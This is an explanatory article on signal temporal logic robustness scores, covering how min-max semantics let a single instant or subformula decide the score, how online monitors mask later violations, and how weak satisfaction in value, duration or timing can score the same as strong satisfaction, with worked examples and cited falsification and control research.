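# How min-max robustness scores in signal temporal logic hide weak satisfaction

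## What is a robustness score, and how do min and max compute it?

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for timed requirements on changing quantities, such as a car's speed or the pressure in a steam condenser. Engineers use it mainly for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) opens with the requirement that a car's speed stay below 120 for 30 seconds. A program can check a recorded drive against this requirement and return yes or no. It can also return a number, called the drive's *robustness*, which is positive if the car stayed below the limit and negative if it went above. The size of the number is the gap between the limit and the car's highest speed during those 30 seconds.

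Fainekos and Pappas (2009) defined this score for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. Donzé and Maler (2010) restated it for STL and gave an algorithm for computing it in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. They wanted more than a yes-or-no verdict because such a verdict doesn't show how close a signal is to the limit. Under a limit x ≤ c, a value slightly above c gets the same verdict as one far above it, and the same is true of values below c. But measurements are noisy and the constants in a model are often guesses, so a marginal verdict may change with the next measurement. Fainekos and Pappas illustrate this with two signals that both meet the requirement "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units". One of them only just meets it, and fails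 when they add a little bounded noise.

### Signals, predicates and operators

A signal records one or more quantities over time, either continuously or as a list of samples. The smallest piece of an STL formula is a predicate, a comparison of the form f(x) ≥ 0, where f turns the quantities at one instant into a single number called the predicate margin. For "speed below 120", the margin is 120 minus the speed, so it is 7 at a speed of 113 and −5 at 125. A predicate may also combine several quantities, as in Donzé and Maler's example x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 ≥ 0.

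Signal temporal logic builds formulas from predicates using "not", "and", "or", and three temporal operators. "Always φ" means that φ holds at every instant of a time window, and "eventually φ" means that φ holds at one or more instants in the window. "φ until ψ" means that ψ becomes true at some instant in the window and that φ holds up to then. Only "not", "and" and "until" are necessary. "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ". Engineers also often use "if φ then ψ", which is short for "(not φ) or ψ".

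An operator's time window is measured from the instant at which the operator is evaluated, which matters when operators are nested. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), which covers a yearly contest between testing tools, includes a benchmark about a line of five cars. The benchmark requires that always, during the first 70 seconds, the gap between the last two cars eventually reaches 15 within the following 30 seconds. Each instant of the first 70 seconds therefore starts its own 30-second window.

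### The recursive definition

Standard robustness follows the structure of the formula, from the predicates upwards. Writing ρ(φ, t) for the score of formula φ at time t, the rules are these:

| Formula | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| predicate f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)), the predicate margin |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
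| always φ, window [a, b] | minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| eventually φ, window [a, b] | maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ until ψ, window [a, b] | maximum, for t′ from t+a to t+b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t to t′ |

A signal's score is the score of the whole formula at time 0. For continuous signals, the definitions use infimum and supremum instead of minimum and maximum because a signal may approach an extreme value without reaching it.

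"Always" gets a minimum for the same reason as "and": it is one long conjunction over instants, and a conjunction is only as safe as its weakest member. "Eventually" is one long disjunction, so its best instant counts. The rule for "until" looks worse than it is. Each t′ in the window is a candidate for the moment at which ψ comes true. A candidate is worth no more than the margin of ψ at that moment, and no more than the lowest value φ had on the way there. The score is that of the best candidate. Since the formula "true" has a score of plus infinity, it is never the smaller of two numbers, and "true until ψ" comes down to the plain maximum that "eventually" should have. (Authors differ on whether φ must still hold at the instant t′ itself. Donzé and Maler leave that instant out of the inner minimum, while Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for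 Cyber-Physical Systems*, include it.)

### A drive scored by hand

Suppose a logger records a car's speed every five seconds for half a minute. The last three columns hold the margins of three predicates.

| Time (s) | Speed | below 120 | at least 110 | at most 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 36 | −26 | 20 |
| 5 | 97 | 23 | −13 | 7 |
| 10 | 108 | 12 | −2 | −4 |
| 15 | 117 | 3 | 7 | −13 |
| 20 | 113 | 7 | 3 | −9 |
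| 25 | 106 | 14 | −4 | −2 |
| 30 | 102 | 18 | −8 | 2 |

"Always, for 30 seconds, speed below 120" scores 3, the minimum of the third column, which comes from the sample at 15 seconds. "Eventually, within 30 seconds, speed at least 110" scores 7, the maximum of the fourth column. Their conjunction scores 3, the smaller of the two values, and the negation of the first formula scores −3.

An example of an "until" requirement is that the speed stays below 120 until it has come back down to 104, at some time between 20 and 30 seconds. The candidate times are 20, 25 and 30 seconds. At 20 seconds the speed is still 9 above 104, so the score is −9. At 25 seconds the score is −2. At 30 seconds the speed is 2 below 104 and its smallest margin below 120 up to then was 3, so the score is the smaller of the two, 2. The overall score is the maximum of the three, 2, so the drive narrowly meets the requirement.

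Nested operators are scored with the same min and max, working from the inside out. Suppose that from every instant in the first 20 seconds, the speed must reach 100 within the next 10 seconds. The windows that open at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds have top speeds of 108, 117, 117, 117 and 113, so their scores are 8, 17, 17, 17 and 13. The outer "always" takes the minimum of these, which is 8.

These calculations treat the samples as the whole signal. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, hold each value constant until the next sample, while Donzé and Maler connect the samples with straight lines. With either method, the drive above peaks at 117. The real car may have reached 121 at second 17, in which case the true score is −1, not 3. Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions on the sampling and on how fast the signal can change under which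 a result for the samples also holds for the continuous signal.

### Soundness and the perturbation guarantee

Two properties explain the definition's popularity. The first is soundness: if the score is positive, the signal satisfies the formula, and if it is negative, the signal violates it. This holds for every STL formula, however deeply nested. *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*, by Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues, treats soundness as the property that any rival score ought to have, because an unsound score can be positive for a signal that violates the formula, and a search for violations then misses it.

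A score of exactly zero doesn't show whether a signal satisfies the formula. Fainekos and Pappas point out that the distance to a boundary is zero whether or not the boundary belongs to the permitted set. "Speed below 120" and "speed at most 120" therefore have identical scores on every signal, although a car that peaks at exactly 120 violates the first and satisfies the second. In practice, few people mind. The contest report uses a strict inequality in one of its benchmarks, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a non-strict one in the same benchmark, and the choice doesn't affect their search.

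The second property is why the score is called robustness. If the score is r and every predicate margin changes by less than the absolute value of r at every instant, the verdict stays the same. Donzé and Maler state the property this way for margins, reformulating a result that Fainekos and Pappas had proved for distances between signals. It holds because the definition uses only minima, maxima and sign changes. If every margin in the table shifts by less than 3, in either direction, then the minimum and maximum of any set of them also shift by less than 3, and changing a number's sign doesn't affect the size of its shift. The final score therefore shifts by less than 3, so a score of 3 stays positive. Any drive whose speed differs from the recorded speed by less than 3 at every instant also stays below 120.

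When a predicate combines several quantities, its margin can drift more than any one of them does. If x₁ and x₂ each drift by 0.1, the margin of x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 ≥ 0 can drift by 0.3, and 0.3 is the number to compare with the score. The guarantee also assumes that the timing of events doesn't change, so it covers a speedometer that reads slightly low but not a car that brakes a second late. Donzé and Maler proposed a separate measure for timing errors.

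Fainekos and Pappas prove that, for a satisfied formula built from predicates using only "and" and "always", the score equals the true distance to the nearest violating signal. The 3 in the speed example is therefore exact, because adding 3 at second 15 puts the car at the limit. With "or", "eventually" and "until", the score can be less than the true distance, but never more. Their example is a quantity that rests at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Any signal between −2 and 2 satisfies this, so the true tolerance is 2, but each option has a margin of 1, so the larger margin, which is the score, is also 1. In a more extreme case, the quantity must always be either at least 0 or at most 0. No signal can violate that, yet a signal that rests at 0 scores 0. For this reason, Fainekos and Pappas reserve the name "robustness degree" for the true distance and call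 the min-max value an "estimate". Later authors mostly dropped the distinction. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, for instance, use "robustness degree" for the min-max value.

### Making the number small, making it large

Engineers use the score in two main ways, one seeking low scores and the other high ones. Falsification is a search for an input that makes a system violate its requirement. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual loop, in which an optimizer guesses an input signal, a simulator runs the system on it, and a monitor computes the robustness of the output. If the score is negative, the input is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise the optimizer uses the scores so far to guess an input that might score lower, and the loop repeats until it reaches the limit on simulations. A yes-or-no result would not distinguish one satisfying run from another, so the optimizer would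 have no direction to follow.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use the example of a simulated car with automatic transmission, whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6 in the first 20 seconds, for a score of about +0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and the score is −0.21, so this input is a counterexample that violates the requirement. In the 2025 contest results that they reproduce, uniform random sampling found no counterexample in any of ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each. The tool FReaK, which fits a simplified model to the system and searches for the model's least robust trajectory, needed 4.8 simulations on average to find one.

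Most of the field works this way. Khandait and colleagues describe robustness as the typical guide for the tools in the contest, but not an essential one. For two requirements on gear changes, the ATheNA team gave their tool's automatic score a weight of zero and guided the search with only a hand-written measure.

Controller synthesis is the reverse problem of finding control inputs that make the system satisfy its requirement. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) surveys it for robots, with tasks such as staying within range of a wifi router. The score for that task is the network's radius minus the robot's greatest distance from the router along its path. A planner can use the score in two ways. In *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta,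 2019), the planner minimizes a quantity such as fuel use, subject to the constraint that the trajectory satisfies the formula, which a positive score ensures. Alternatively, the planner can maximize the score itself to satisfy the formula as robustly as possible.

Of these uses, constraints rely only on the score's sign, which soundness guarantees. Falsifiers and maximizing planners also rely on its size, because they compare satisfying signals with one another and treat the higher score as the better behaviour. Mehdipour and colleagues state the assumption that a higher score shows stronger satisfaction, before criticizing the min-max version of it. Neither soundness nor the perturbation guarantee establishes that assumption. The perturbation guarantee concerns one kind of strength, tolerance to errors in value, and an engineer may have meant others.

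In the worked example, the seven speeds gave a score of 3, which was the margin at second 15. A car that stayed at 117 for the whole half minute would also have scored 3. Donzé and Maler's paper includes a drawing of three clearly different signals that have the same score. The score therefore leaves out information about the signal, some of which may matter to the people who wrote the requirement.

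## How does a single instant come to decide the whole score?

Standard robustness uses only minima, maxima and changes of sign. The minimum of several numbers is one of those numbers, and so is the maximum, whereas a mean or a sum would draw on all of them. However deeply an engineer nests the operators, the score of the whole formula therefore equals the margin of one predicate at one instant, perhaps with its sign reversed. (A continuous signal with jumps can be an exception, since it may approach an extreme value without reaching it.)

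Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, name two effects of using min and max. *Locality* means that the signal's value at a single time point determines the score. *Masking* means that only one part of the formula determines the score, however well the signal satisfies the others.

Locality and masking usually occur together, but they are different. "Always, for 30 seconds, speed below 120" has only one predicate, so there is no other part to mask. Its score is still local because it comes from the instant at which the car is fastest. If the formula instead requires two cars to be below 120 at a single instant, locality is trivial because there is only one instant, but the slower car is masked. When the faster car is 3 below the limit, the score is 3 whether the slower one is 4 or 60 below it.

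Mehdipour and colleagues also argue that masking keeps optimizers from getting the gradient information they need to improve a solution, while locality makes solutions brittle to noise. The perturbation guarantee ensures that a signal with a score of 2 still satisfies the formula under any noise smaller than 2, but it doesn't cover larger noise. Suppose x must be at least 0 at some point, and one signal reaches 2 for a single sample while another stays at 2 for ten samples. Both score 2. A disturbance of 3 that hits one sample can make the first signal fail the requirement, but the second still has nine samples that meet it. An optimizer that uses only the score has no basis for choosing the second signal over the first.

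### Tracing the instant through nested operators

In this example, a quantity x has the values 3, 1, 4 and 2 at steps 0 to 3. The requirement is "eventually within steps 0 to 2, always for steps 0 to 1, x is at least 0". This means x must be at least 0 at some step from 0 to 2 and also at the step right after it.

The inner "always" takes the minimum of each pair of neighbouring samples. The pairs are (3, 1), (1, 4) and (4, 2), so the minima are 1, 1 and 2. The outer "eventually" takes the maximum of these, so the score is 2, which comes from the sample at step 3.

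Raising x at step 0 to 100 changes the first pair to (100, 1), whose minimum is still 1, so the score stays at 2. Lowering x at step 1 to −50 lowers the first two minima to −50, but the third is still 2, so the score is too. If we make both changes and also raise x at step 2 to 1,000, the resulting signal 100, −50, 1,000, 2 has the same score as 3, 1, 4, 2.

The sample at step 1 or step 2 could determine the score instead of the one at step 3 if its value changed enough. The table shows the score as one sample varies and the other three stay fixed.

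| Step | Value of x | Score as this sample alone varies | Slope at the present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | always 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 while x is below 2, then equal to x, then 4 once x passes 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 while x is below 1, then equal to x, then 2 once x passes 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 while x is below 1, then equal to x, then 4 once x passes 4 | 1 |

In a larger formula, nobody wants to find the deciding sample by trying out changes. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compute it with a recursion that runs alongside the one for the score. Their name for the result is the critical time point. Writing τ(φ, t) for the critical instant of formula φ evaluated at time t, the rules are these:

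| Formula | Critical instant at time t |
|---|---|
| predicate | t |
| not φ | τ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | that of whichever part has the lower score |
| always φ | τ(φ, t*), where t* is the time in the window at which φ scores lowest |
| eventually φ | τ(φ, t*), where t* is the time in the window at which φ scores highest |
| φ until ψ | τ(ψ, t**) or τ(φ, t*), whichever formula scores lower there; t** is the best candidate time for ψ, and t* is the time up to t** at which φ scores lowest |

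The rules for "not" and "and" imply that the critical instant for "or" comes from the part with the higher score. In the example with four samples, the outer "eventually" selects step 2, where the inner formula scores highest. The recursion then evaluates the inner "always" at step 2 and returns step 3, where the value is lower.

The step that the outer operator picks only marks the start of a window, and the signal's value at that step may not affect the score. In the example, x is 4 at step 2, but any value of 2 or more would give the same score. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues make the same point with a continuous signal. For every starting time in a 10-second period, their signal must reach 0 or more at some time between 1 and 3 seconds later. The worst starting time is second 2, whose window runs from second 3 to second 5. The signal is highest at the beginning of that window, so second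 3 is critical. When they lower the signal slightly at second 3, the score falls from 0.6 to 0.54.

The critical instant isn't always the one you would check first, either. In the "until" example of the previous section, the car came closest to 120 at second 15, with 3 to spare. But second 30 is critical, because the car was then only 2 below the 104 it had to reach.

### Zero derivatives, and what happens at ties

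If the deciding value has no ties at any minimum or maximum between its predicate and the top of the formula, a small enough change to any other sample does not change which value is selected. The derivative of the score with respect to each of those other samples is therefore zero. The derivative with respect to the deciding margin is 1, or −1 if an odd number of negations lies above it. If a logger records a speed 100 times a second for 30 seconds, the gradient has 3,001 entries, and 3,000 of them are zero. When the deciding predicate combines several quantities, the gradient can have a nonzero entry for each, but only at the deciding instant. For x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 ≥ 0, these entries are 1 and 2.

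These zeros are slopes with respect to the signal, which an engineer usually controls only indirectly. In the near miss of the car with automatic transmission, the critical instant was second 20. Throttle settings before then affect the speed at second 20, so the score has a slope with respect to them. The last two throttle settings, at about 42 and 50 seconds, come too late to affect that speed. The chain rule carries the one non-zero entry back to the inputs that can change the critical value. The effects of those inputs at other instants drop out of the calculation.

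Many falsifiers treat the simulator as a black box and never compute a derivative. They have the same problem on flat stretches of the score, where changing the input changes the signal but not its critical value.

The derivative may not exist when several samples tie for the minimum or maximum. The car that stays at 117 for the whole half minute has seven samples, all with a margin of 3. Driving slightly faster at one of them lowers the score, but driving slightly slower leaves it at 3 because the other six still have that margin. The slope is therefore 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, and an optimizer has to improve all seven samples at once to raise the score. For "eventually", raising any one of several equal maxima raises the score, and lowering one of them has no effect.

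Exact ties are rare in noisy recordings, but optimization tends to produce them. In the drive from the previous section, the car peaked at 117 at second 15 and was at 113 five seconds later. An optimizer that maximizes the score of "always below 120" first lowers the peak. Once the peak reaches 113, the two samples tie, and the optimizer has to lower both to raise the score further.

Some ties are harmless. In the example with four samples, the first two windows both scored 1 because the sample they share, at step 1, set both minima. If these windows had decided the score, it would still have had a well-defined slope of 1 with respect to that sample's value.

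A recursion that finds the critical instant needs a rule for breaking ties. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues choose the earliest time for "always" and "eventually", and the first-named part for "and". For the car that stays at 117, their procedure returns second 0, although any other second would be equally valid. When the two parts of a conjunction have equal scores, swapping them can also change the critical instant.

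### The critical instant as a hint

Locality also helps in searching for failures, because a program can identify the one instant that decides the score and the search can then concentrate on changing the signal there. LLM-Falsifier, built by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, does this with a language model instead of the usual numerical optimizer.

The prompt contains the STL formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and up to ten of the most recent attempts. For each attempt, it lists the input, the score, the output at a few evenly spaced times, and the critical instant with its output values. For the near miss with the automatic transmission, the prompt lists second 20 as the instant that determines the score, with a speed of 119.6. The model then generates one new input to simulate.

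Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested LLM-Falsifier on 21 requirements from the 2025 falsification contest, using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. They made ten runs per requirement and allowed 100 simulations per run, compared with 1,500 for the contest tools. They ranked tools by the number of successful runs, then by the average number of simulations in those runs. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties. On one of the requirements for the line of five cars, it needed 9.0 simulations on average, while FReaK, the best contest tool there, needed 110.5. It never found a counterexample for four requirements, two of which concern gear changes. Gears are whole numbers, so the score stays at fixed levels such as 0.5, and a slight change to the input often leaves even the critical value unchanged.

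It is harder to tell how much the critical instant contributed. On six of the 14 requirements, the model's first input was a counterexample in every run. The history was still empty at that point, so the critical instant can't have helped.

In a second experiment, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, with and without the critical instant in the prompt and left everything else the same. By their ranking rule, adding it improved the result on ten requirements, worsened it on three and made no difference on eight. Some improvements were tiny, such as a drop from 1.1 simulations to 1.0. One of the larger ones was on a requirement for the automatic transmission, where the average fell from 15.3 simulations to 9.7. Under this requirement, if the engine speed stays at or below 3,000 for 30 seconds, the vehicle speed must stay at or below 35 for the first 4. The critical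 instant probably helps in such cases because the score alone doesn't show which half of the requirement produced it, and an instant after second 4 can only come from the half about the engine. The results that got worse include a benchmark with an F-16 aircraft, which went from 1.9 simulations to 3.2, and one requirement for the line of cars, which went from three successful runs out of ten to none.

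With ten runs per setting, differences of this size could be partly luck. The clearest gain in the experiment came from adding the formula and the signal names to the prompt. For the requirement that the speed not exceed 120, gpt-5-nano needed 25.2 simulations on average, and failed in one run, when the prompt listed only numbered inputs and scores. With the formula and signal names, the average fell to 1.4, and adding the critical instant as well brought it to 1.2.

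The hint depends on the min-max definition. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note that other scores, such as averages, would need a new notion of critical time.

### Masking while the system is still running

So far the signal has been complete, but a monitor in a moving car has only the part recorded up to now, and the final score depends on what comes next. Deshmukh and colleagues compute an interval that contains every score the signal could still end up with. For future instants, they replace the predicate margin with its lowest and highest possible values, then apply the usual minima and maxima to both ends. If the upper end of the interval is negative, the signal violates the requirement however it continues, and if the lower end is positive, the signal satisfies it. Otherwise, the verdict is still open.

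The interval never widens, because each new sample rules out some continuations and adds none. The best achievable score therefore never rises, and the worst never falls. For "always, for 30 seconds, speed below 120", the upper end of the interval is the lowest margin so far. In the recorded drive, it runs 36, 23, 12, 3, 3, 3, 3. It stays at 3 for the last 15 seconds, even though the car slows from 117 to 102.

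This becomes more serious after a violation. Suppose the car reaches 140, slows to 100 and later speeds up to 130, giving margins of −20, 20 and −10. The upper end falls to −20 and stays there through the recovery and the second violation, which goes unreported. Only a speed above 140 would change the reading again.

Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, call the loss of later violations *violation masking* and treat it as a special case of *evolution masking*, in which the monitor fails to show how the system is developing. They use "masking" more broadly than Mehdipour and colleagues do, since here earlier instants mask later ones. The cause is the same, because "always" is a conjunction over instants and the worst one hides the rest.

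Whether this matters depends on what the monitor is for. Deshmukh and colleagues used monitoring to stop long simulations as soon as the verdict was certain, which saved 10 to 20% of simulation time in most of their experiments. For that purpose, anything after the first violation is irrelevant. But a device that warns drivers approaching the speed limit needs the current margin, and a system that keeps operating after a fault needs a record of every fault.

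### Resetting the monitor, or asking what caused the violation

One remedy, proposed by Zhang, Arcaini and Xie (2022) in *Online Reset for Signal Temporal Logic Monitoring*, is to reset the monitor at runtime by detecting when a violation ends and moving the evaluation past it, so that the next violation counts as new. In the example, the reading would recover after the first violation and turn negative again at the second. But between resets the interval still only shrinks, so the monitor still misses improvements during that time.

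The causation monitor of 2023 computes how far the newest sample is from being a cause of a violation, whereas the classic monitor computes the best score that the whole signal can still reach. Zhang and colleagues define the causes as the *violation epoch*, the set of all pairs of a predicate and an instant that contribute to the violation. For "always", the epoch includes every instant at which the inner formula fails, while the recursion for the critical instant would return only the worst of them. A simple version of the monitor outputs whether the current instant belongs to the epoch. The quantitative version outputs a *violation causation distance*, which is negative if the current instant is a cause and positive if it is not.

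For "always, speed below 120", the distance is the current margin, 120 minus the speed. The car that reaches 140, 100 and 130 gets the readings −20, 20 and −10, so both violations and the recovery are visible. For "eventually", a sample can't cause failure while there is still time to succeed, so the monitor takes the larger of the sample's own distance and the best score that the "eventually" can still reach.

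Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must begin to decelerate within 5 time units whenever its speed is above 10. Its speed passes 10 at time 20 and keeps rising, so the violation is certain at time 25. The causation distance is −3 at time 30, but the car then decelerates, and the causation distance is 5 at time 35. The classic upper bound can never return above zero once it is negative.

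The new monitor provably keeps all the information in the classic bounds. The classic upper bound at any time equals the lowest violation causation distance up to that time, and a matching result holds for the lower bound.

The experiments compared the monitors on two simulated systems, one of them a Toyota fuel controller whose air-to-fuel ratio must stay within 0.1 of a reference value. In the run shown in detail, the ratio leaves this band five times. The classic monitor registers only the first violation. The monitor with resets detects all five but reports a constant value of about −0.4 during them, although their severity differs. The quantitative causation monitor shows all five and how severe each one is. It took 15.1 milliseconds on average for this requirement, against 14.6 for the classic monitor. For two more complicated requirements it took nearly twice as long as the classic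 monitor, but this is still short compared with the simulation, which takes about a second.

Nested temporal operators make a direct implementation slow, because it recomputes the same intermediate distances for every overlapping window. *CauMon* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) stores these distances and finds minima with a sliding-window algorithm, which makes the monitor about as fast as the classic one.

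Causation monitoring restores the information by reporting one number for each instant, but it doesn't change the score of the finished signal. A falsifier or planner that needs a single number per run still has to combine those numbers, and if it takes the minimum of the violation distances, the result is standard robustness.

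## Which weak behaviours score the same as strong ones?

In Donzé and Maler's drawing, three signals must each be above zero at some moment in a time window. All three have the same score because they peak at the same height inside the window. The first is positive for a large part of the window, the second only for a short spike, and the third rises above zero just before the window closes. A fourth signal, a copy of the third shifted slightly later, violates the requirement.

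The spike is weak in duration and the late signal in timing. A behaviour can also be weak in value, because a quantity comes close to its limit, or weak in one part of a formula while comfortably meeting the rest. Whether a weakness shows up in the score depends on which of these kinds it is and on the operator.

The min-max definition is still the usual one, so these ties affect current tools. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes it as the most common choice in testing and monitoring. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) reports that many motion planners optimize it and only a few optimize robustness to shifts in time.

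### Weakness in value

The scores for "always" and "and" reflect a small margin, so they are accurate for anyone who only wants to know how close a system came to its limit.

A minimum leaves out only margins at least as large as the one it returns. A maximum leaves out smaller margins, so "eventually" and "or" can give a good score to a signal with poor values elsewhere. This is often acceptable, since "eventually" requires only one good instant and "or" requires only one satisfied subformula.

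The score for "always" doesn't show how often the margin is small. Mehdipour and colleagues illustrate this with three signals that must stay above 0.5 at five consecutive steps. The first has a margin of 0.5 throughout and scores 0.5. The second has the same margin except at one step, where it drops to 0.1. The third has a margin of 0.1 at every step. The second and third signals both score 0.1, although the second comes near the limit only once and the third stays near it throughout.

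Whether this tie is misleading depends on the errors one expects. If a sensor reads 0.15 too high at every step, neither signal actually meets the requirement, and the equal scores are fair. If instead each step has its own independent error, which exceeds 0.1 in the harmful direction one time in ten and never reaches 0.5, the signal with one small margin fails 10% of the time. The signal with five small margins fails 41% of the time, since the chance that all five steps still meet the requirement is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

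The same tie appears when a requirement states how long a condition must last. *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (Ahmad, Vasile and colleagues, 2023) uses a related logic with a "hold" operator, whose score is the minimum over the period held. In the paper's example, a quantity must stay at 4 or more for six time steps, somewhere between time 0 and time 10. Two traces score 0.099, although one generally has larger margins. Only its fourth point lies close to the limit, and that point determines its score.

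### Weakness in duration

The score for "eventually" doesn't show whether a signal met the condition at more than one step. In another example by Mehdipour and colleagues, a signal must exceed 0.5 at some step from 1 to 4. One signal exceeds it at all four steps, another at two, and a third only at step 1. All three peak at 1 and therefore score 0.5, although an average over the steps would distinguish them.

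The longer-lasting signal is safer if a disturbance hits only one step, as with the earlier signals that stayed at 2 for one sample or for ten. If every sample drops by 0.6, all three signals fail.

Mehdipour and colleagues give a continuous version with two step responses. A step response is a system's output after its input jumps from one level to another, and here it must exceed 1.2 at some time. One system rises above 1.2 only briefly, while the other stays above it for much longer. Both peak at 1.5, so both score 0.3. Sampling fewer than 15 times a second would miss the brief overshoot, and the score would then be zero or negative.

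In many systems an overshoot is a fault, and the engineer would instead require the response never to exceed 1.2. This requirement is the negation of the first, so both systems now score −0.3. A momentary violation therefore scores the same as a lasting one, just as a momentary success did under the first requirement.

Halder and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that can pass a broken-down vehicle only by leaving its lane. On one path the car returns to the lane afterwards, and on another it does not. The car strays equally far over the left boundary in each case, so both paths get the same score for "always stay in the lane". A planner designed to break this rule as little as possible can't use the score to choose the better path.

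Their remedy keeps min and max but changes the score of the predicate. They add a term for how long a violation lasts to the term for its size, with a weight that sets how much duration counts relative to distance. The path that returns to the lane then scores better. But because the outer operator is still a minimum, a car that leaves the lane twice in the same way would tie with a car that leaves it once.

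### Weakness in timing

After heavy braking, an airbag must operate within 10 milliseconds. Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, point out that under the STL version of this requirement, an airbag that operates after 1 millisecond scores the same as one that takes 9.99. They model the airbag as a variable that jumps from −1 to 1, so both score 1, while an airbag that takes 10.01 milliseconds scores −1.

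A car's speed changes more gradually than an airbag's state, but the problem is similar. Another requirement in the paper is that a car reach 80 km/h within 10 seconds. Suppose two cars each exceed 80 km/h at a single sample, one early and one at the last permitted moment. The last two rows of the table show the same drives delayed by 2 seconds.

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
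| early car | 60 | 85 | 75 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 5 |
| late car | 60 | 62 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 85 | 5 |
| early car, delayed | 60 | 60 | 85 | 75 | 70 | 70 | 5 |
| late car, delayed | 60 | 60 | 62 | 65 | 70 | 75 | −5 |

Both cars score 5. The early car could be delayed by 8 seconds and still score 5, but a 2-second delay makes the late car fail. The perturbation guarantee doesn't cover this delay, because the delay changes the late car's speed at second 10 by 10 km/h, more than the score of 5.

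The score does guarantee some tolerance to delay if the quantity changes slowly. The late car never gains more than 5 km/h per second, so a delay of less than 1 second changes its speed by less than 5 km/h, and the car still passes. In general, a signal with score r still passes after any delay shorter than r divided by its fastest rate of change. This formula guarantees no tolerance for the airbag, because its variable jumps.

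Many requirements repeat the deadline, so that at every time something must happen within the next 5 seconds. Suppose a logger samples x once per second, and from each second between 0 and 15, x must be at least 0 at some point in the following 5 seconds. Let x be 2 when the event happens and −3 otherwise. In one signal the event happens every 2 seconds, and in another every 6 seconds, at seconds 0, 6, 12 and 18. Each window covers six samples, so it contains three events of the frequent signal and one of the sparse signal. The highest value in every window is 2 for both signals, so both score 2.

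If the sparse signal's event at second 6 comes one second late, the window from second 1 to second 6 contains no event, and the score falls to −3. The frequent signal could skip two events in a row and still score 2. Delaying all the sparse signal's events by one second does no harm, because the gaps between them stay the same. The score doesn't show the sparse signal's weakness, which is the length of its gaps. It also doesn't show how many gaps are long, since a signal with an event every 2 seconds and a single gap of 6 seconds also scores 2.

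Events outside the window don't affect the score. The car with the 2-second delay reaches 85 at second 12, but it gets the same −5 as a car that never exceeds 75. With "always", the score ignores how long a condition lasts beyond the required time. Akazaki and Hasuo's example is a transmission that must stay in first gear for 50 milliseconds after shifting into it. The purpose is probably to limit wear from frequent shifting, so staying longer would be better. But a shift after 51 milliseconds scores the same as a shift after a full second.

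Donzé and Maler measure timing errors separately, using time robustness. The version for delays measures, at each instant, how long the predicate has already been true or, as a negative number, how long it has been false. The usual minima and maxima then combine these durations. If the result is s, delaying events by less than s can't change the verdict. Measured from the moment of braking, and assuming that an airbag stays deployed, the result is 9 milliseconds for the fast airbag and 0.01 for the slow one. A mirror-image version covers events that come too early. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses only the version for delays, on the grounds that delays are more common in practice.

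Time robustness separates the airbags, but it leaves out how large the margins are, and its own minima and maxima create new ties. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2022) describes two signals that must stay above a limit from time 15 to time 60. Both fail, but one spends longer above the limit. They tie on standard robustness because they are equally far below the limit at their worst. They also tie on time robustness because the same violation determines both scores.

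Buyukkocak and Aksaray instead measure how far the time window would have to change for the signal to pass. If a task is due between times 5 and 10 and the system completes it at time 15, the end of the window has to move by 5. Unlike the standard score, this measure distinguishes a task completed slightly late from one never completed.

### Weakness in another part of the formula

Buyukkocak and Aksaray then add a second task, dropping to a lower limit at some time between 75 and 120. One of their two signals completes this task and the other narrowly fails. Neither signal's time robustness changes, because the violation of the first task is still the worst.

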